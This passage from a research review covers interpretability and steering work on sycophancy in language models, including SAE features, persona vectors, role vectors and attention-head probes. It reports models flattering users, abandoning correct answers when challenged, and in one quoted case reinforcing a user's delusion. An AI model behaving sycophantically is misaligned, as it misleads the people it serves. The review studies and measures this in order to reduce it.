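Jain and colleagues divided agreement by motive instead of subject, using the approval-seeking, conflict-avoidant and warm personas described in the previous section. For each persona, they subtracted the neutral persona's activations in the same situation and found the 50 main directions of the differences. At layer 18 of Gemma‑2‑9B, the strongest of these directions were almost the same for all three personas and accounted for about 40% of the variation. The personas differed mainly in weaker directions. These results suggest how sycophancy could be partly unified across motives.

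A single sycophancy vector could therefore work by moving a model along the shared part, even if different motives also have their own representations. Discussing earlier work that steered sycophancy as a whole, Vennemeyer and colleagues similarly argue that a vector computed from mixed examples can overlap with the directions for agreement and praise, and so change both at once.

The evidence that these motives are distinct internal states is weaker. From layer 14 onwards, probes identified the persona perfectly, while language-model judges identified the source of a reply from its text only about 58% of the time. But the researchers read the activations at the end of a prompt that still contained the persona's description, so the probes may only have detected which instructions the model had received.

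Jain and colleagues checked this with 80 situations that had no persona instructions, and probes still separated the three motives with 96.7% accuracy at layer 18. But each motive was paired with a different kind of situation: a vulnerable person for warmth, a chance of reward for approval-seeking and a hostile person for conflict avoidance. The researchers acknowledge that the probes could have recognised the situation without detecting any motive. Probes trained on the personas performed at chance (33%) on these situations at layer 18. After the researchers standardised each set of activations separately, accuracy rose to 58% at that layer and 82% at layer 22. This suggests that the two sets share some structure, but not that the model has three motives.

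The study didn't test whether steering could change one motive into another, and it found only limited differences in how the model processes them. Disabling 26 of the 96 attention heads examined affected the warm persona more than the other two, but no head selectively affected either of the others.

### Separate directions with a common cause

Even if agreement and praise have separate directions, they could share a cause earlier in the model's processing. For example, an estimate that the user wants approval could affect both which answer the model gives and whether it adds a compliment. The model could still represent agreement and praise along separate directions once the reply was written.

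The persona experiment shows that one change to the input can increase both behaviours, though not by the same amount. On a scale from 0 to 1, a judge gave the neutral persona's replies an average of 0.39 for agreement and 0.14 for flattery. The approval-seeking persona's replies scored 0.95 and 0.82. The conflict-avoidant persona's replies scored 0.90 and 0.52, even though its description doesn't mention flattery.

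Researchers looking for such a cause in an ordinary assistant would have to examine activations from before the reply begins, since vectors computed from finished replies reflect the result. They could then remove a candidate representation and see whether unsolicited praise and agreement with false claims both become less common, while agreement with true claims stays the same. If only the praise or only the agreement with false claims changed, the candidate would not be a general source of sycophancy.

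## Single features for praise and warmth

The praise direction in the previous section came from replies that researchers had written and labelled as flattering. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) can find a candidate direction without such labels.

### The praise feature in Claude 3 Sonnet

The best-known example is from *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, May 2024), which described features in Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's mid-sized model. The researchers trained three SAEs, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features, on activations from the model's middle layer. One feature activated on extravagant compliments such as "Your wisdom is unquestionable", and they labelled it sycophantic praise. When they turned it up, the model told a user who claimed to have invented the saying "Stop and smell the roses" that they were an unparalleled genius.

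The example shows that the feature's direction can make a model flatter someone, but without the use test, it doesn't show that Claude's everyday flattery depended on the feature. Templeton and colleagues warn against reading much into the existence of such features, because knowing about lies is different from lying. Similarly, a model can recognise praise without flattering anyone.

"Scaling Monosemanticity" judged features on whether the concept is present when the feature is active, and on whether changing the feature's activation changes the model's behaviour accordingly. For four simple features, including one for the Golden Gate Bridge, strong activations almost always matched the label and weak ones did so less often. It was harder to measure how reliably a feature activates when its concept appears, so a praise feature could respond only to praise and still miss much of it.

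### Why a label need not predict the effect of steering

An SAE uses different vectors to detect a feature and to write it back into the activation. In simplified form, for a feature with encoder vector e and decoder vector d,

z = max(0, x·e + b)

reconstruction = z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + a constant.

Here x is the model's activation, b is a learned offset and z is how active the feature is. Researchers usually label a feature by looking at texts where z is high, and z depends on e. They usually steer by adding a multiple of d. The effect of steering depends on how later layers respond to d, which the texts that activate the feature don't directly show.

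Zhang, Wang and Su (2026), in *From Representations to Behaviors*, found a clear case of the mismatch while looking for personality features in DeepSeek‑R1‑Distill‑Llama‑8B. They wrote pairs of sentences about reactions to the same situation, one typical of a person high in a trait and the other of a person low in it. One feature at layer 23 was active in 88.4% of the highly conscientious sentences and 9.6% of the others, and its average activation was nearly 14 times as high in the highly conscientious ones. Yet steering with it hardly changed the output. From the strongest negative setting to the strongest positive one, the model's answer to a question about a complex situation described remaining calm and focused.

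A feature for extraversion separated its sentences less sharply, at 93.4% and 25.8%, but had a much larger effect. Turning it down made the model promise to be "kind and respectful", and turning it up made it "full of energy and enthusiasm".

Such mismatches were common. Three psychologists reviewed the steered outputs for 723 candidate features, all of which had already passed a test of how well they separated the two kinds of sentence. The psychologists accepted only 138, or 19%, as producing coherent text with a clear shift in the trait. A language-model judge accepted 286, but the psychologists accepted only 103 of those. A study that relies on such a judge alone could therefore overstate how many features work.

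The trait closest to warmth was agreeableness. The feature the researchers chose for it, at layer 9, often activated most strongly on words such as "gently", "empathy" and "compassion", although the most common token among its strongest activations was "and". The feature didn't depend on exact wording. After the researchers rewrote the sentences with different vocabulary and grammar, it was active in 224 of 500 agreeable sentences and 64 of 500 disagreeable ones, compared with 202 and 45 before.

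### What a sycophancy vector is made of

Researchers can also start from a vector known to affect sycophancy and look for SAE features that add up to it. In 2024, one group tried this with Phi‑3 Mini, an open model with 3.8 billion parameters. They computed a sycophancy vector at layer 20 from multiple-choice answers that did or didn't match the user's view, then searched for the three features whose weighted sum came closest to it.

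One of the three features activated on answers, some of them incorrect. Another seemed to respond to repeated phrases, and the third activated after someone had chosen a multiple-choice option. None was obviously a feature for flattery or agreement. The feature linked to repetition also tended to be most active on correct answers. Choosing the option where it was most active gave 56.1% accuracy on a general knowledge test, compared with 68.8% for the model itself, but the pattern did not hold on a second test.

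When steered with the three features and asked whether everyone should eat candy for every meal, the model wrote that it agreed that this was not a good idea. The original vector had made it say yes and drift into broken text about healthy eating, and at a slightly higher strength the output became noise. The features seem to have captured the habit of opening with "Yes, I agree" but not the acceptance of the claim that should follow. In two generations of Gemma models, the group found no small set of features that reproduced the effect of a sycophancy vector.

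The method did better on refusal. Two features reproduced the refusal direction in Phi‑3 Mini, and the texts that activated them were recognisably about refusing or apologising. So the failure with sycophancy doesn't mean that SAEs never capture a behaviour. The sycophancy vector came from multiple-choice tests and may have contained a lot about their format.

A later experiment compared sycophancy and refusal in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, using Llama Scope, a public collection of SAEs. At each layer from 7 to 25, the researcher selected features that pointed in a similar direction to the difference-in-means vector for either behaviour, then estimated how much each feature contributed to that behaviour. Refusal peaked at layer 11 and sycophancy around layer 18. No feature appeared in both lists, whether the researcher kept the top 5, 10 or 20 at each layer.

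The lack of overlap is weaker evidence than it seems. Each layer has its own dictionary, so a feature at layer 11 can't match one at layer 18 even if both represent the same thing. Of the 11 layers for which the researcher gives counts, only five had at least one feature above the threshold for each behaviour. Choosing candidates by their similarity to two different vectors also made overlap less likely.

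The definition of sycophancy was also unusual. The prompts stated that three other AIs had agreed on a wrong answer, so the pressure came from peers rather than the user. The strongest sycophancy feature was about ten times as active with that statement in the prompt as without it, but it also responded to logical and mathematical notation. The SAEs came from the base model, which adds some uncertainty about how well they describe the released model.

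### Steering with the encoder

If a feature's label depends on its encoder vector, it might make sense to intervene with that vector as well. A method from September 2025 does this by selecting the 16 features that best track an unwanted behaviour and training a linear classifier on them, which combines their encoder vectors into one. It then removes that direction from the model's activation by orthogonal projection. The usual alternative, masked reconstruction, subtracts z times d for each chosen feature. In Llama 3 8B Instruct, the projection substantially reduced both aggressiveness and sycophancy, with gains up to 3.6 times those of masked reconstruction. This ratio doesn't measure how much sycophancy remained, since such a ratio can be large when the weaker method does very little.

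One possible reason for the gain is that an SAE sets weak features to zero. Suppose a feature activates only when x·e exceeds 1, and a mildly flattering text gives 0.8. Masked reconstruction subtracts nothing, because z is zero, but projection still removes the 0.8. Projection also doesn't depend on how accurately the decoder rebuilds the activation.

Combining features matters because single features are often mixtures. In the same researchers' work on images, a feature for "male" also carried information about being human, including hair and eyes, so removing it damaged other abilities. Subtracting the "female" feature from it cancelled what the two had in common. A praise feature could similarly mix praise with being addressed as "you", and removing it would remove both. But a classifier's weighted combination of 16 encoder vectors is close to an ordinary linear probe restricted to directions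 that the SAE suggests, so the method's success is not evidence for a single sycophancy feature.

### How features compare with simpler methods

*AxBench* (2025) tested steering methods on 500 concepts. A language model rated each steered text from 0 to 2 on whether it was fluent, followed the instruction and included the concept. The overall score was the harmonic mean of the three:

score = 3 / (1/fluency + 1/instruction + 1/concept).

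Ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give a score of 1.5, and a zero on any rating makes the score zero. A method therefore scores poorly if it forces the concept into every sentence but ruins the answer. Prompting averaged 0.894, difference-in-means vectors 0.239 and SAE features 0.165. Methods that were better at detecting a concept weren't reliably better at steering towards it, which fits the mismatch in the personality experiments.

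Bad labels could explain part of the SAEs' low score, since steering with a feature that doesn't match its label will fail however good the SAE is. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, tested this in Gemma 2 9B. They took their labels from topic tags, such as "baseball", that users had given to posts on 11 Stack Exchange forums, instead of having a language model guess labels from example texts. They matched each tag to features that were active on most posts with the tag and few without it, and kept only features that scored well on a measure of influence over the output.

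With these labels, SAE features performed nearly as well as LoRA, a lightweight form of fine-tuning, but worse than prompting. The result is a fair correction to *AxBench*, though it describes the best features rather than typical ones, because the pipeline kept at most 50 matches at a time. A topic such as baseball is also easier to steer towards than a social attitude, because mentioning baseball is enough to score, while a reply needs more than a mention of warmth to be warm.

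Zhang, Wang and Su provide a comparison on traits. They asked the model for advice on realistic situations and recorded how often it chose the option typical of a high level of the trait. They counted an answer as valid if it was coherent and clearly picked an option. In each pair of figures in the table, the first is for steering up and the second is for steering down.

| Method | Agreeable choices (71% unsteered) | Valid answers | Neurotic choices (21% unsteered) | Valid answers |
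|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAE feature | 78% / 63% | 94% / 99% | 44% / 10% | 96% / 94% |
| Difference-in-means vector | 81% / 42% | 99% / 99% | 93% / 13% | 14% / 28% |
| Persona prompt | 76% / 61% | 99% / 97% | 22% / 13% | 97% / 98% |

Zhang, Wang and Su stress that their features kept the answers valid. This was an advantage for neuroticism, where the difference-in-means vector left few usable answers. For agreeableness, however, that vector changed the choices more than the single feature did, and the answers stayed valid. The steering strengths weren't matched, which may explain some of these differences. None of the choices measured compliance, because the person asking for advice had not stated a view for the model to accept.

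### A feature for being in a conversation

A feature can change how much a model validates people even if its label has nothing to do with praise. In *No Matter Who You Are*, Sun, Jun and colleagues (2026) looked for features of "addressivity", the literary theorist Mikhail Bakhtin's term for language being directed at someone. They suspected that training a model to respond to and satisfy a user links addressivity to sycophancy.

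The researchers studied the base and released versions of Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. To find one kind of feature, they gave a model the same texts with instructions either to respond to someone or to continue the text. They selected the feature whose average activity rose most in the conversational case and the one whose activity rose most in the continuation case. They then steered the model by adding each feature's decoder vector.

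The table gives results from two tests. The validation score measures how much the model validated the feelings and views of people who asked an online forum whether they had behaved badly. The other test measures compliance as the share of correct answers the model dropped after the user objected.

| Model | Measure | Unsteered | Conversation feature | Continuation feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
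| Gemma, released | Validation | 0.50 | 0.81 | 0.41 |
| | Dropped answers | 75% | 85% | 74% |
| Llama, released | Validation | 0.50 | 0.62 | 0.25 |
| | Dropped answers | 72% | 75% | 67% |
| Gemma, base | Validation | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| | Dropped answers | 58% | 56% | 61% |
| Llama, base | Validation | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.06 |
| | Dropped answers | 48% | 52% | 29% |

Sun, Jun and colleagues conclude that steering affects sycophancy only in the released models. That holds for validation, but the base version of Llama dropped far fewer answers when steered with the continuation feature, a larger effect than any in the released models on that test. In a direct comparison of base and released versions, steering raised the share of forum posters the model absolved by 8 percentage points in the released Gemma and by less than 1 in its base version. In Llama, the increases were 37 points in the released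 version and 20 in the base version. Later training seems to strengthen the effect of steering on sycophancy in both families, though the effect can exist before that training.

In a separate experiment, the researchers trained a base model on conversations that labelled the user "John". The model was about as sycophantic towards people with other names as towards John. A model may therefore validate people partly because it is in a conversation, without estimating what this particular person thinks of it. Removing the addressivity directions from the models' weights usually made the models worse at working out who was being spoken to, which suggests that they use the directions for this. To find out whether everyday sycophancy also depends on these directions, researchers would need to remove them and then test the models for sycophancy.

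### One neuron for warmth and distance

A feed-forward block contains thousands of neurons, each of which adds its own fixed vector to the residual stream in proportion to how active it is. Neurons are a natural target for steering a model without training an SAE. Chawla and Dhiman (2026), in *Single-Coordinate Activation Steering for Controllable Social Stance in Language Models*, used one to make a chatbot character more distant. The neuron, L9N7515 in Qwen3.5‑4B, is number 7515 of the 9,216 in layer 9, counting from zero.

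To find it, they wrote a guarded and an eager reply to each of eight messages. For example, the replies to "Can we meet again soon?" were "Maybe next week. I am busy, but we will see." and "Yes, please! How about tomorrow? I can not wait." They ranked neurons by the average difference in activity between the two kinds of reply, weighted by the length of the vector each neuron writes. An earlier attempt compared guarded replies with the style of an ordinary assistant, but the neurons it found either had little effect or made the character sound like a help desk.

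The strength of steering is a dose d. If m is the typical length of an activation after that layer and w is the vector that the neuron writes, the researchers raise the neuron's activity by

Δa = d × m / |w|.

For example, if m = 50, |w| = 2 and d = 0.3, they add 7.5 to the neuron, which adds a vector of length 15 (30% of m) to the residual stream.

Three language models rated how distant each reply was, from 1 (fully engaged) to 5 (holding back). The messages were new, and a short prompt told the model it was Sam, a 27-year-old texting a friend.

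| Condition | Average distance, range over three raters |
|---|---|
| Unsteered | 1.08–1.17 |
| Three random neurons in layer 9, dose +0.3 | 1.17–2.00 |
| L9N7515, dose +0.3 | 2.58–2.96 |
| L9N7515, dose +0.4 | 3.08–3.29 |

The neuron clearly had a stronger effect than the three random ones, though each condition had only 27 replies to nine messages. The human evidence was thin, with one reviewer comparing pairs of replies without knowing which was steered. Many pairs seemed about the same, but when the two seemed different, the reviewer judged the steered reply more distant than its random control.

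Steering also worked in both directions within a conversation, but the positive dose had a much larger effect. The average distance was 3.05–3.43 on turns with a dose of +0.3, 1.39–1.55 on turns with −0.3, and 1.52–1.65 without steering. Sam was already so eager that there was little room for more warmth, so these results are better evidence that the neuron can make the character colder than that it can make it warmer.

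Coherence fell from about 4.9 out of 5 without steering to 4.2–4.6 with it. At a dose of +0.5, the replies stopped becoming more distant and became vaguer. Sam also became less helpful. When asked for 9 times 6, Sam answered correctly in all three trials without steering but in only one at +0.3, where some replies were along the lines of "Who cares about math". That looks more like a general unwillingness to engage than a guarded attitude toward a friend.

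The effect depended heavily on the character and was slight without the Sam prompt. On six ordinary assistant tasks, a dose of +0.3 lowered warmth only from 3.28 to 3.06 on a five-point scale, and +0.5 lowered it to 2.78. Task quality fell from 4.06 to 3.97 at +0.3 and 3.89 at +0.5. The label "warmth neuron" would therefore describe the neuron's role in Sam better than its role in the model generally. Chawla and Dhiman did not test whether a colder Sam was less likely to accept a friend's false claim.

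## Persona and rapport vectors

Researchers wrote eight pairs of replies by hand to find the neuron that made Sam distant. To make a persona vector, they need only a short description of a trait, because language models write the rest of the material. Researchers have used persona vectors to change how sycophantic a model is while it runs, and to stop a model from learning sycophancy. They have also made related vectors from roles such as a sceptic or a judge, and from examples of empathy and politeness.

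### From a written description to a vector

Chen and colleagues introduced the method in *Persona Vectors* in July 2025. Lambert's example starts from the description "excessive agreeableness and flattery". A large model turns that description into pairs of system prompts, the instructions a model reads before a conversation. One prompt in each pair encourages sycophancy and the other discourages it. The model under study answers questions under both prompts, and a judge model filters out replies that don't show the intended behaviour.

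Researchers then average the activations over the tokens of each reply. The persona vector, v, is the mean of these averages for sycophantic replies minus the mean for non-sycophantic replies. They compute v at several layers and keep the vector that steers the model most strongly.

To monitor a model, researchers project the activation at the last token of the prompt onto v. A high score predicts a sycophantic reply before the model starts generating it. But a system prompt that asks for flattery could also raise the score, so a correct prediction may show only that the activation encodes the instruction. Researchers can also use v to steer the model toward or away from sycophancy, or to screen training data for examples with unusually high projections onto v.

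Studies of persona vectors usually use a judge model to score sycophancy from 0 to 100. The description of sycophancy combines agreement with flattery, which Vennemeyer and colleagues could steer separately, so the score doesn't measure compliance alone. It could fall because the model gives fewer compliments, even if the model accepts just as many false claims.

### Adding the vector during training

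Researchers can also add the sycophancy vector while fine-tuning a model on sycophantic examples, then remove it afterwards. Oddly, this makes the model learn less sycophancy.

Suppose the examples require a score of 10 along v and the model starts at 2. Ordinary training would change the weights until the score rose by 8. If the researchers add the 8 themselves, the weights need not change to raise the score, and it is still 2 once they remove the vector. If they add 12, the score becomes 14, which is too high for the examples, so training pushes the model's own contribution down towards −2.

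*Shifting the Gradient* (Grant, Gillioz and colleagues, 2026) reports this kind of reversal in Qwen2.5‑7B. For all six traits examined, including sycophancy, adding the trait's vector made training push activations away from the trait. In more detailed tests with an "evil" persona, removing the push along the vector from the training signal weakened the protection but didn't eliminate it, so the reversal is only part of the explanation. The protection was specific to the trait, since a sycophancy vector left 95% of the evil behaviour in place.

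Adding the evil vector also interfered with harmless learning. In one test, the evil examples were written entirely in capital letters, a style the model should have been free to learn. The vector lowered the evil score from 92 to 38, but it also cut the use of capitals from 99% to 51%.

Grant and colleagues also tried inoculation prompting, which adds a written request for the trait during training and doesn't require finding a vector. Without protection, the model's sycophancy score reached 94. One fixed request throughout training kept it to about 6 on average, while drawing at random from three requests kept it to 41.

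*Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering* (Tang, Murillo and colleagues, 2026) tested the original method on sycophancy in three models. Fine-tuning without the vector produced sycophancy scores of 89 to 100. The table shows the scores with the vector at its greatest strength, and how adding it changed how often the models complied with harmful requests on two safety tests.

| Model | Sycophancy score | Harmful compliance, HarmBench | Harmful compliance, XSTest |
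|---|---|---|---|
| Llama‑3.1‑8B | 28 | 8% → 12% | 8.5% → 6.5% |
| Qwen2.5‑7B | 60 | 20% → 14% | slight rise |
| Qwen2.5‑14B | 76 | 48% → 48% | 42% → 59% |

The protection was partial, and the two safety tests gave conflicting results on side effects. Each figure comes from a single run, so the smaller changes may be noise, but the 17-point rise in the largest model is less likely to be. General knowledge scores would not have revealed this rise, since they changed by at most 2.1 points.

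Subtracting the vector from the original models while they ran brought sycophancy below 6, with little loss of coherence. This was easier because those models hadn't been trained on sycophantic examples.

### Which traits respond to steering

In *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, Bas and Novak (2025) compared steering with prompting on 50 behaviours in Llama 3.1 8B. They built each vector from 200 examples and added it at layer 15. A judge scored how strongly the replies showed the intended behaviour.

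| Category | Steering | Prompting |
|---|---|---|
| Personality traits | 90.8 | 87.9 |
| Misaligned behaviour, including sycophancy | 71.3 | 69.4 |
| Character types, such as pirates | 67.1 | 88.7 |
| Public figures, such as Marie Curie | 51.4 | 89.1 |

Sycophancy was one of the behaviours where steering outperformed prompting the most. Bas and Novak suggest that steering works for general dispositions but can't supply the knowledge needed to imitate a particular person. Safety training may also contribute to steering's advantage, if it makes a model resist written instructions to misbehave.

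The small advantages in the first two rows came with large losses in coherence and relevance. Across all behaviours, coherence averaged 49 out of 100 with steering and about 88 with prompting, while relevance to the question averaged 44 with steering and about 80 with prompting. The ranking of categories is uncertain. When Bas and Novak varied the strength of steering, character types reached higher peaks than personality traits, the reverse of the order in their final comparison.

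*What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (Zeng, Emami and Choi, 2026) extended the method to 53 traits in Qwen3‑8B and gpt‑oss‑20b. In gpt‑oss‑20b, sycophancy and excessive validation were among the five traits that steering increased most. Steering barely changed empathy in either model because both already showed it strongly. The researchers call such traits "natural", meaning they score at least 70 without steering and gain no more than 10 points with it.

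The gap between empathy and excessive validation fits the idea that training encourages empathy and discourages excessive validation. But a trait that starts at 95 cannot gain more than 5 points, so a small gain doesn't show that the trait is hard to steer. Subtracting the vectors would have been a better test, but Zeng and colleagues didn't do this systematically. They also didn't compare their vectors with random ones.

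### Roles and the Assistant Axis

Researchers can start by asking a model to play a character, rather than by describing a trait. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) did this in *The Assistant Axis* with 275 roles in Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. For each role, they combined five system prompts with 240 questions, kept the replies in which the model took on the role, and averaged the activations.

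The main direction of variation ran from theatrical characters, such as bards and ghosts, to evaluators, reviewers and consultants. The models' ordinary assistant persona was near the evaluator end. Lu and colleagues defined the Assistant Axis as the average activation of the ordinary assistant minus the average activation across the roles.

Models moved away from the assistant end when users disclosed emotional distress or pressed them about their nature. In one conversation, a simulated user became convinced that Qwen was conscious and mentioned that family members were worried. Qwen replied, "You're not losing touch with reality."

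To prevent such drift, the researchers used activation capping. If v is the axis scaled to length 1 and τ is the lowest score they allow, the new activation is

h′ = h − min(h·v − τ, 0) v.

With τ = 5, an activation that scores 3 gains 2v, while one that scores 7 stays the same. When Lu and colleagues replayed the user's messages with capping, Qwen hedged and no longer reinforced the delusion. They describe the original replies as sycophantic, but the example is a single conversation. Their main tests measured harmful answers, which capping reduced by nearly 60% on prompts that told the model to adopt a harmful persona. They didn't measure agreement or deference across many conversations.

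### Sceptical roles against a dedicated vector

Kelkar and colleagues measured agreement while applying several of these role vectors and the Assistant Axis, to test whether vectors not designed for sycophancy could reduce it as well as a dedicated one. The role vectors were the same kind as those for the conformist roles described earlier. They computed the dedicated vector from about 2,000 pairs of sycophantic and honest answers.

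Compliance here again means matching the user's stated opinion on a philosophy question. The main measure was

m = log p(matching answer) − log p(other answer),

which averaged 1.01 in Gemma and 3.00 in Qwen before steering. The table shows the change in m and, in brackets, the change in the share of matching answers in percentage points.

| Vector | Gemma 2 27B | Qwen 3 32B |
|---|---|---|
| Dedicated sycophancy vector, subtracted | −0.88 (−8.9) | −1.97 (−20.9) |
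| Skeptic | −0.71 (−9.6) | −1.82 (−18.1) |
| Devil's Advocate | −0.52 (−8.7) | −2.27 (−16.6) |
| Judge | −0.56 (−9.3) | −1.70 (−4.4) |
| Assistant Axis | −0.38 | −2.41 |
| Average of ten random vectors | −0.15 (+3.0) | −0.76 (−1.6) |

On average, the three roles achieved 68% of the dedicated vector's reduction in m in Gemma and 98% in Qwen. The Gemma result is more convincing because random vectors had little effect there, and subtracting their average effect from both reductions leaves the share at about 68%.

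In Qwen, the random vectors' average effect was about two-fifths the size of the three roles' average effect. At the strength used for the dedicated vector, random vectors lowered m by 1.10, more than half of the dedicated vector's effect. Much of the 98% could therefore reflect Qwen's sensitivity to any disturbance. The Judge vector lowered m by 1.70 but changed only a net 4.4% of answers. A large change in m therefore need not mean that the model agrees much less often.

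A role's name did not reliably predict how steering towards it would affect sycophancy. Steering towards Contrarian reduced sycophancy in Gemma, but in Qwen steering away from it did, and the same was true of Scientist. The researchers left both roles out of the averages. The Assistant Axis result is also surprising, because adding the axis moves a model towards the assistant persona, which one might expect to cause sycophancy. Evaluator and examiner roles lie near the assistant end of the axis, so it may contain some of their critical attitude.

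The sceptical vectors didn't make Qwen reject everything. With the Skeptic or Judge vector added, it gave the right answer on eight true and eight false factual claims. The unsteered model did too, so these easy questions could show whether steering introduced errors, but not whether it reduced sycophancy.

### Why nearly unrelated directions can have the same effect

The role vectors were almost at right angles to the dedicated vector, with cosines between −0.17 and 0.17. This is less puzzling than it sounds. For a small push αv, the change in m is roughly

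change in m = α(g·v),

where g is the gradient, which gives the rate at which m changes with each number in the activation. Only the part of v that lies along g affects m. Suppose that g = (1, 0, 0) and take two vectors of length about 1:

a = (0.3, 0.95, 0) and b = (0.3, 0, 0.95).

Vectors a and b both change m by 0.3α, yet the cosine between them is only 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09, because the rest of each vector points in a direction that doesn't affect m. A cosine of 0.3 with g is still large for an activation with 5,000 numbers. A random vector would typically have a cosine of about 1/√5000 = 0.014 with g, so a and b would be about 20 times as effective at changing m.

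*On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (Venkatesh and Kurapath, 2026) makes a similar argument for all of a model's output scores together. Let J be the matrix that converts a small change in the activation into changes in those scores. If J·v₀ = 0, then the steering vectors v and v + v₀ have the same effect. When such a v₀ exists, behaviour alone can't show which vector is the "real" one.

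Their experiments support this less strongly than the algebra does. In Llama‑3.1‑8B, they computed one agreeableness vector by difference in means and another from the main direction of variation. The cosine between them was −0.33, but steering with either gave nearly the same agreeableness scores. If effects were linear, partly opposed vectors would tend to have partly opposite effects. The similar scores could instead mean that neither vector changed agreeableness much.

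Kelkar and colleagues subtracted the dedicated vector because it points towards sycophancy. In Gemma, the three sceptical role vectors had zero or slightly positive cosines with it, so adding them moved the model slightly towards sycophancy along that vector, if at all. If effects are roughly linear, the reduction in sycophancy must have come from the rest of each role vector, so the role vectors are not weak copies of the dedicated vector.

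The vectors could still act on the same later process, as a and b do. Or one vector might weaken the model's tendency to repeat the user's opinion while another helps it recall counterarguments. Cosines can't distinguish these possibilities. Researchers would have to find where the effects of both vectors meet in later layers, block that point, and see whether both vectors lose their effect.

### Polite wording and real concessions

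Rapport vectors are meant to change how a model relates to the other person in a conversation. Chebrolu, Jaidka and Yeo (2025), in *From Passive to Persuasive*, steered Llama‑3.1‑8B towards empathy in text-message conversations and towards cooperative bargaining between buyers and sellers. They used a form of activation patching to choose where to steer, then added a difference-in-means vector there.

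In single replies, steering made the buyer's language more cooperative. Indirect requests rose from 24% to 37% and expressions of gratitude from 38% to 44%, while direct language fell from 30% to 19%. Price improvement, measured against the price in the original dialogue, rose only from 0.40% to 0.52%, a difference of 18 cents on a $150 item. The baseline model had received written instructions, so the comparison doesn't isolate what the vector added to an unsteered model.

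These figures mostly describe manner. "Would you consider $120?" is more polite than "I'll give you $120", but the offer is the same. Compliance in a negotiation would mean accepting a worse deal because the other side pushed for it. The paper lists agreement rate as a measure but reports no result for it in the main text. That result would be ambiguous anyway, since a buyer can reach more agreements by bargaining well or by giving in. A clearer test would set a maximum price for the buyer and count how often steering made it agree to pay above that limit.

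The choice of where to steer also mixed politeness with compliance. In one of the prompts used to make it, a buyer asks to pay $120 for an item listed at $150. In the desired completion this was "possible", and in the undesired one it was "impossible". The contrast is between granting and refusing a request, which has little to do with politeness.

In the text-message conversations, steering raised the average rate of hedges and apologies in single replies by just under 2 percentage points. Over several turns, the share of positive replies rose from 33% in the baseline to about 78% with or without steering, so the increase can't be attributed to the vector. Some steered replies were absurdly warm. In a chat about who someone was sledding with, the model wrote, "You have grown up into such an amazing person."

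Steering can also make a model sound less agreeable without changing its answer. When a user posing as John Locke argued that all knowledge comes from experience, unsteered Gemma flattered him and sided with his view. Kelkar and colleagues found that with the Skeptic vector, Gemma wrote "I must respectfully disagree" but gave the same multiple-choice answer.

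## Steering against giving in to user pressure

Researchers have been subtracting sycophancy vectors from models since 2023. The early vectors targeted agreement with a user's opinions. In later experiments, researchers tried to make a model keep a correct answer when the user objects, and the results conflict.

### Panickssery's vectors in Llama 2

Nina Panickssery made the first widely cited sycophancy vectors in the summer of 2023. *Reducing sycophancy and improving honesty via activation steering* used the base version of Llama 2 7B and questions from users who first describe themselves and their views, such as a PhD student who thinks private firms have too much influence over language research. Panickssery ran the model on each question twice, once with the answer that matched the user's view and once with the other answer, and recorded the activation at the last token in layer 29 of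 32. The vector was the average difference between the two activations over 5,000 pairs.

Adding the vector lowered the model's score on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, and subtracting it raised the score. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the model predicted seven years of bad luck with the vector added and a broken mirror with it subtracted. These questions don't state a user's opinion, so Panickssery concluded that agreeing with opinions and repeating falsehoods have a partly shared cause that involves modelling what people believe.

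*Modulating sycophancy in an RLHF model via activation steering* extended the work to the chat version of the model. When asked to choose between being right and being liked, the unsteered model chose being liked, but with the vector subtracted, its answer favored being honest and respected. Panickssery suggested that the model has a fairly concentrated "decision node" that weighs sounding good to the user against describing reality.

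The evidence doesn't establish that subtracting the sycophancy vector makes a model more honest. Panickssery noticed that subtracting it sometimes caused factual errors by making the model disagreeable. TruthfulQA is built around popular errors, so a model that contradicts popular beliefs can score better without becoming more honest.

Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, tested steering vectors for seven behaviours, each built from pairs of prompts that differed only in the answer letter. Sycophancy was one of the weakest cases. On 50 new questions, steering in either direction lowered the average probability that Llama 2 13B Chat gave to the sycophantic answer, from 0.63 without steering to 0.56 with the vector subtracted and 0.60 with it added. For willingness to accept changes from developers, the corresponding probabilities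 were 0.57, 0.45 and 0.83. GPT‑4 rated the sycophancy of written answers from the 7B model on a scale that ran to 10. The score fell from 0.58 to 0.26 with subtraction and rose to 1.26 with addition, both small changes on that scale.

The link to honesty also looked weaker. Subtracting the vector improved TruthfulQA scores only slightly and lowered the 13B model's average probability of a correct answer on a general knowledge test from 0.63 to 0.58. Kelkar and colleagues later found that their sceptical role vectors preserved accuracy when the user was right, but a dedicated sycophancy vector did not.

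### Probes in the attention heads

None of those tests had a user dispute a correct answer. *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads* (Genadi, Nwadike and colleagues, 2026) studied this case in Gemma‑3‑4B and Llama‑3.2‑3B. The model answered a TruthfulQA question, and the user replied, "I don't think that's right, are you sure?" Compliance here is the share of correct first answers that the model replaced with wrong ones.

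The researchers trained linear probes to distinguish conversations in which the model gave in from those in which it didn't. In Gemma, probes on the residual stream reached 99.6% accuracy at layer 15, and probes on the feed-forward blocks reached 97.3% around layer 10. Probes on attention heads were highly accurate for only a small group of heads, mostly in the middle layers. The researchers then used the probes' weights as steering directions.

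| Intervention | Gemma‑3‑4B gave in | Llama‑3.2‑3B gave in |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40.7% | 51.7% |
| Prompt asking for truthfulness | 40.7% | 37.5% |
| Probe direction, residual stream | 41.2% | 44.2% |
| Probe direction, feed-forward blocks | 43.9% | 44.4% |
| Probe direction, selected heads | 34.4% | 25.0% |
| Random direction, heads | 45.1% | 42.7% |

The probe direction clearly beat a random direction only when it was used to steer attention heads, and the effect was much stronger in Llama than in Gemma. The published percentages fit a test set of 164 questions. If that is the right size, the number of correct answers that Llama abandoned under user pressure fell from 44 of 85 to 21 of 84 with steering. In Gemma it fell from 35 of 86 to 31 of 90, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

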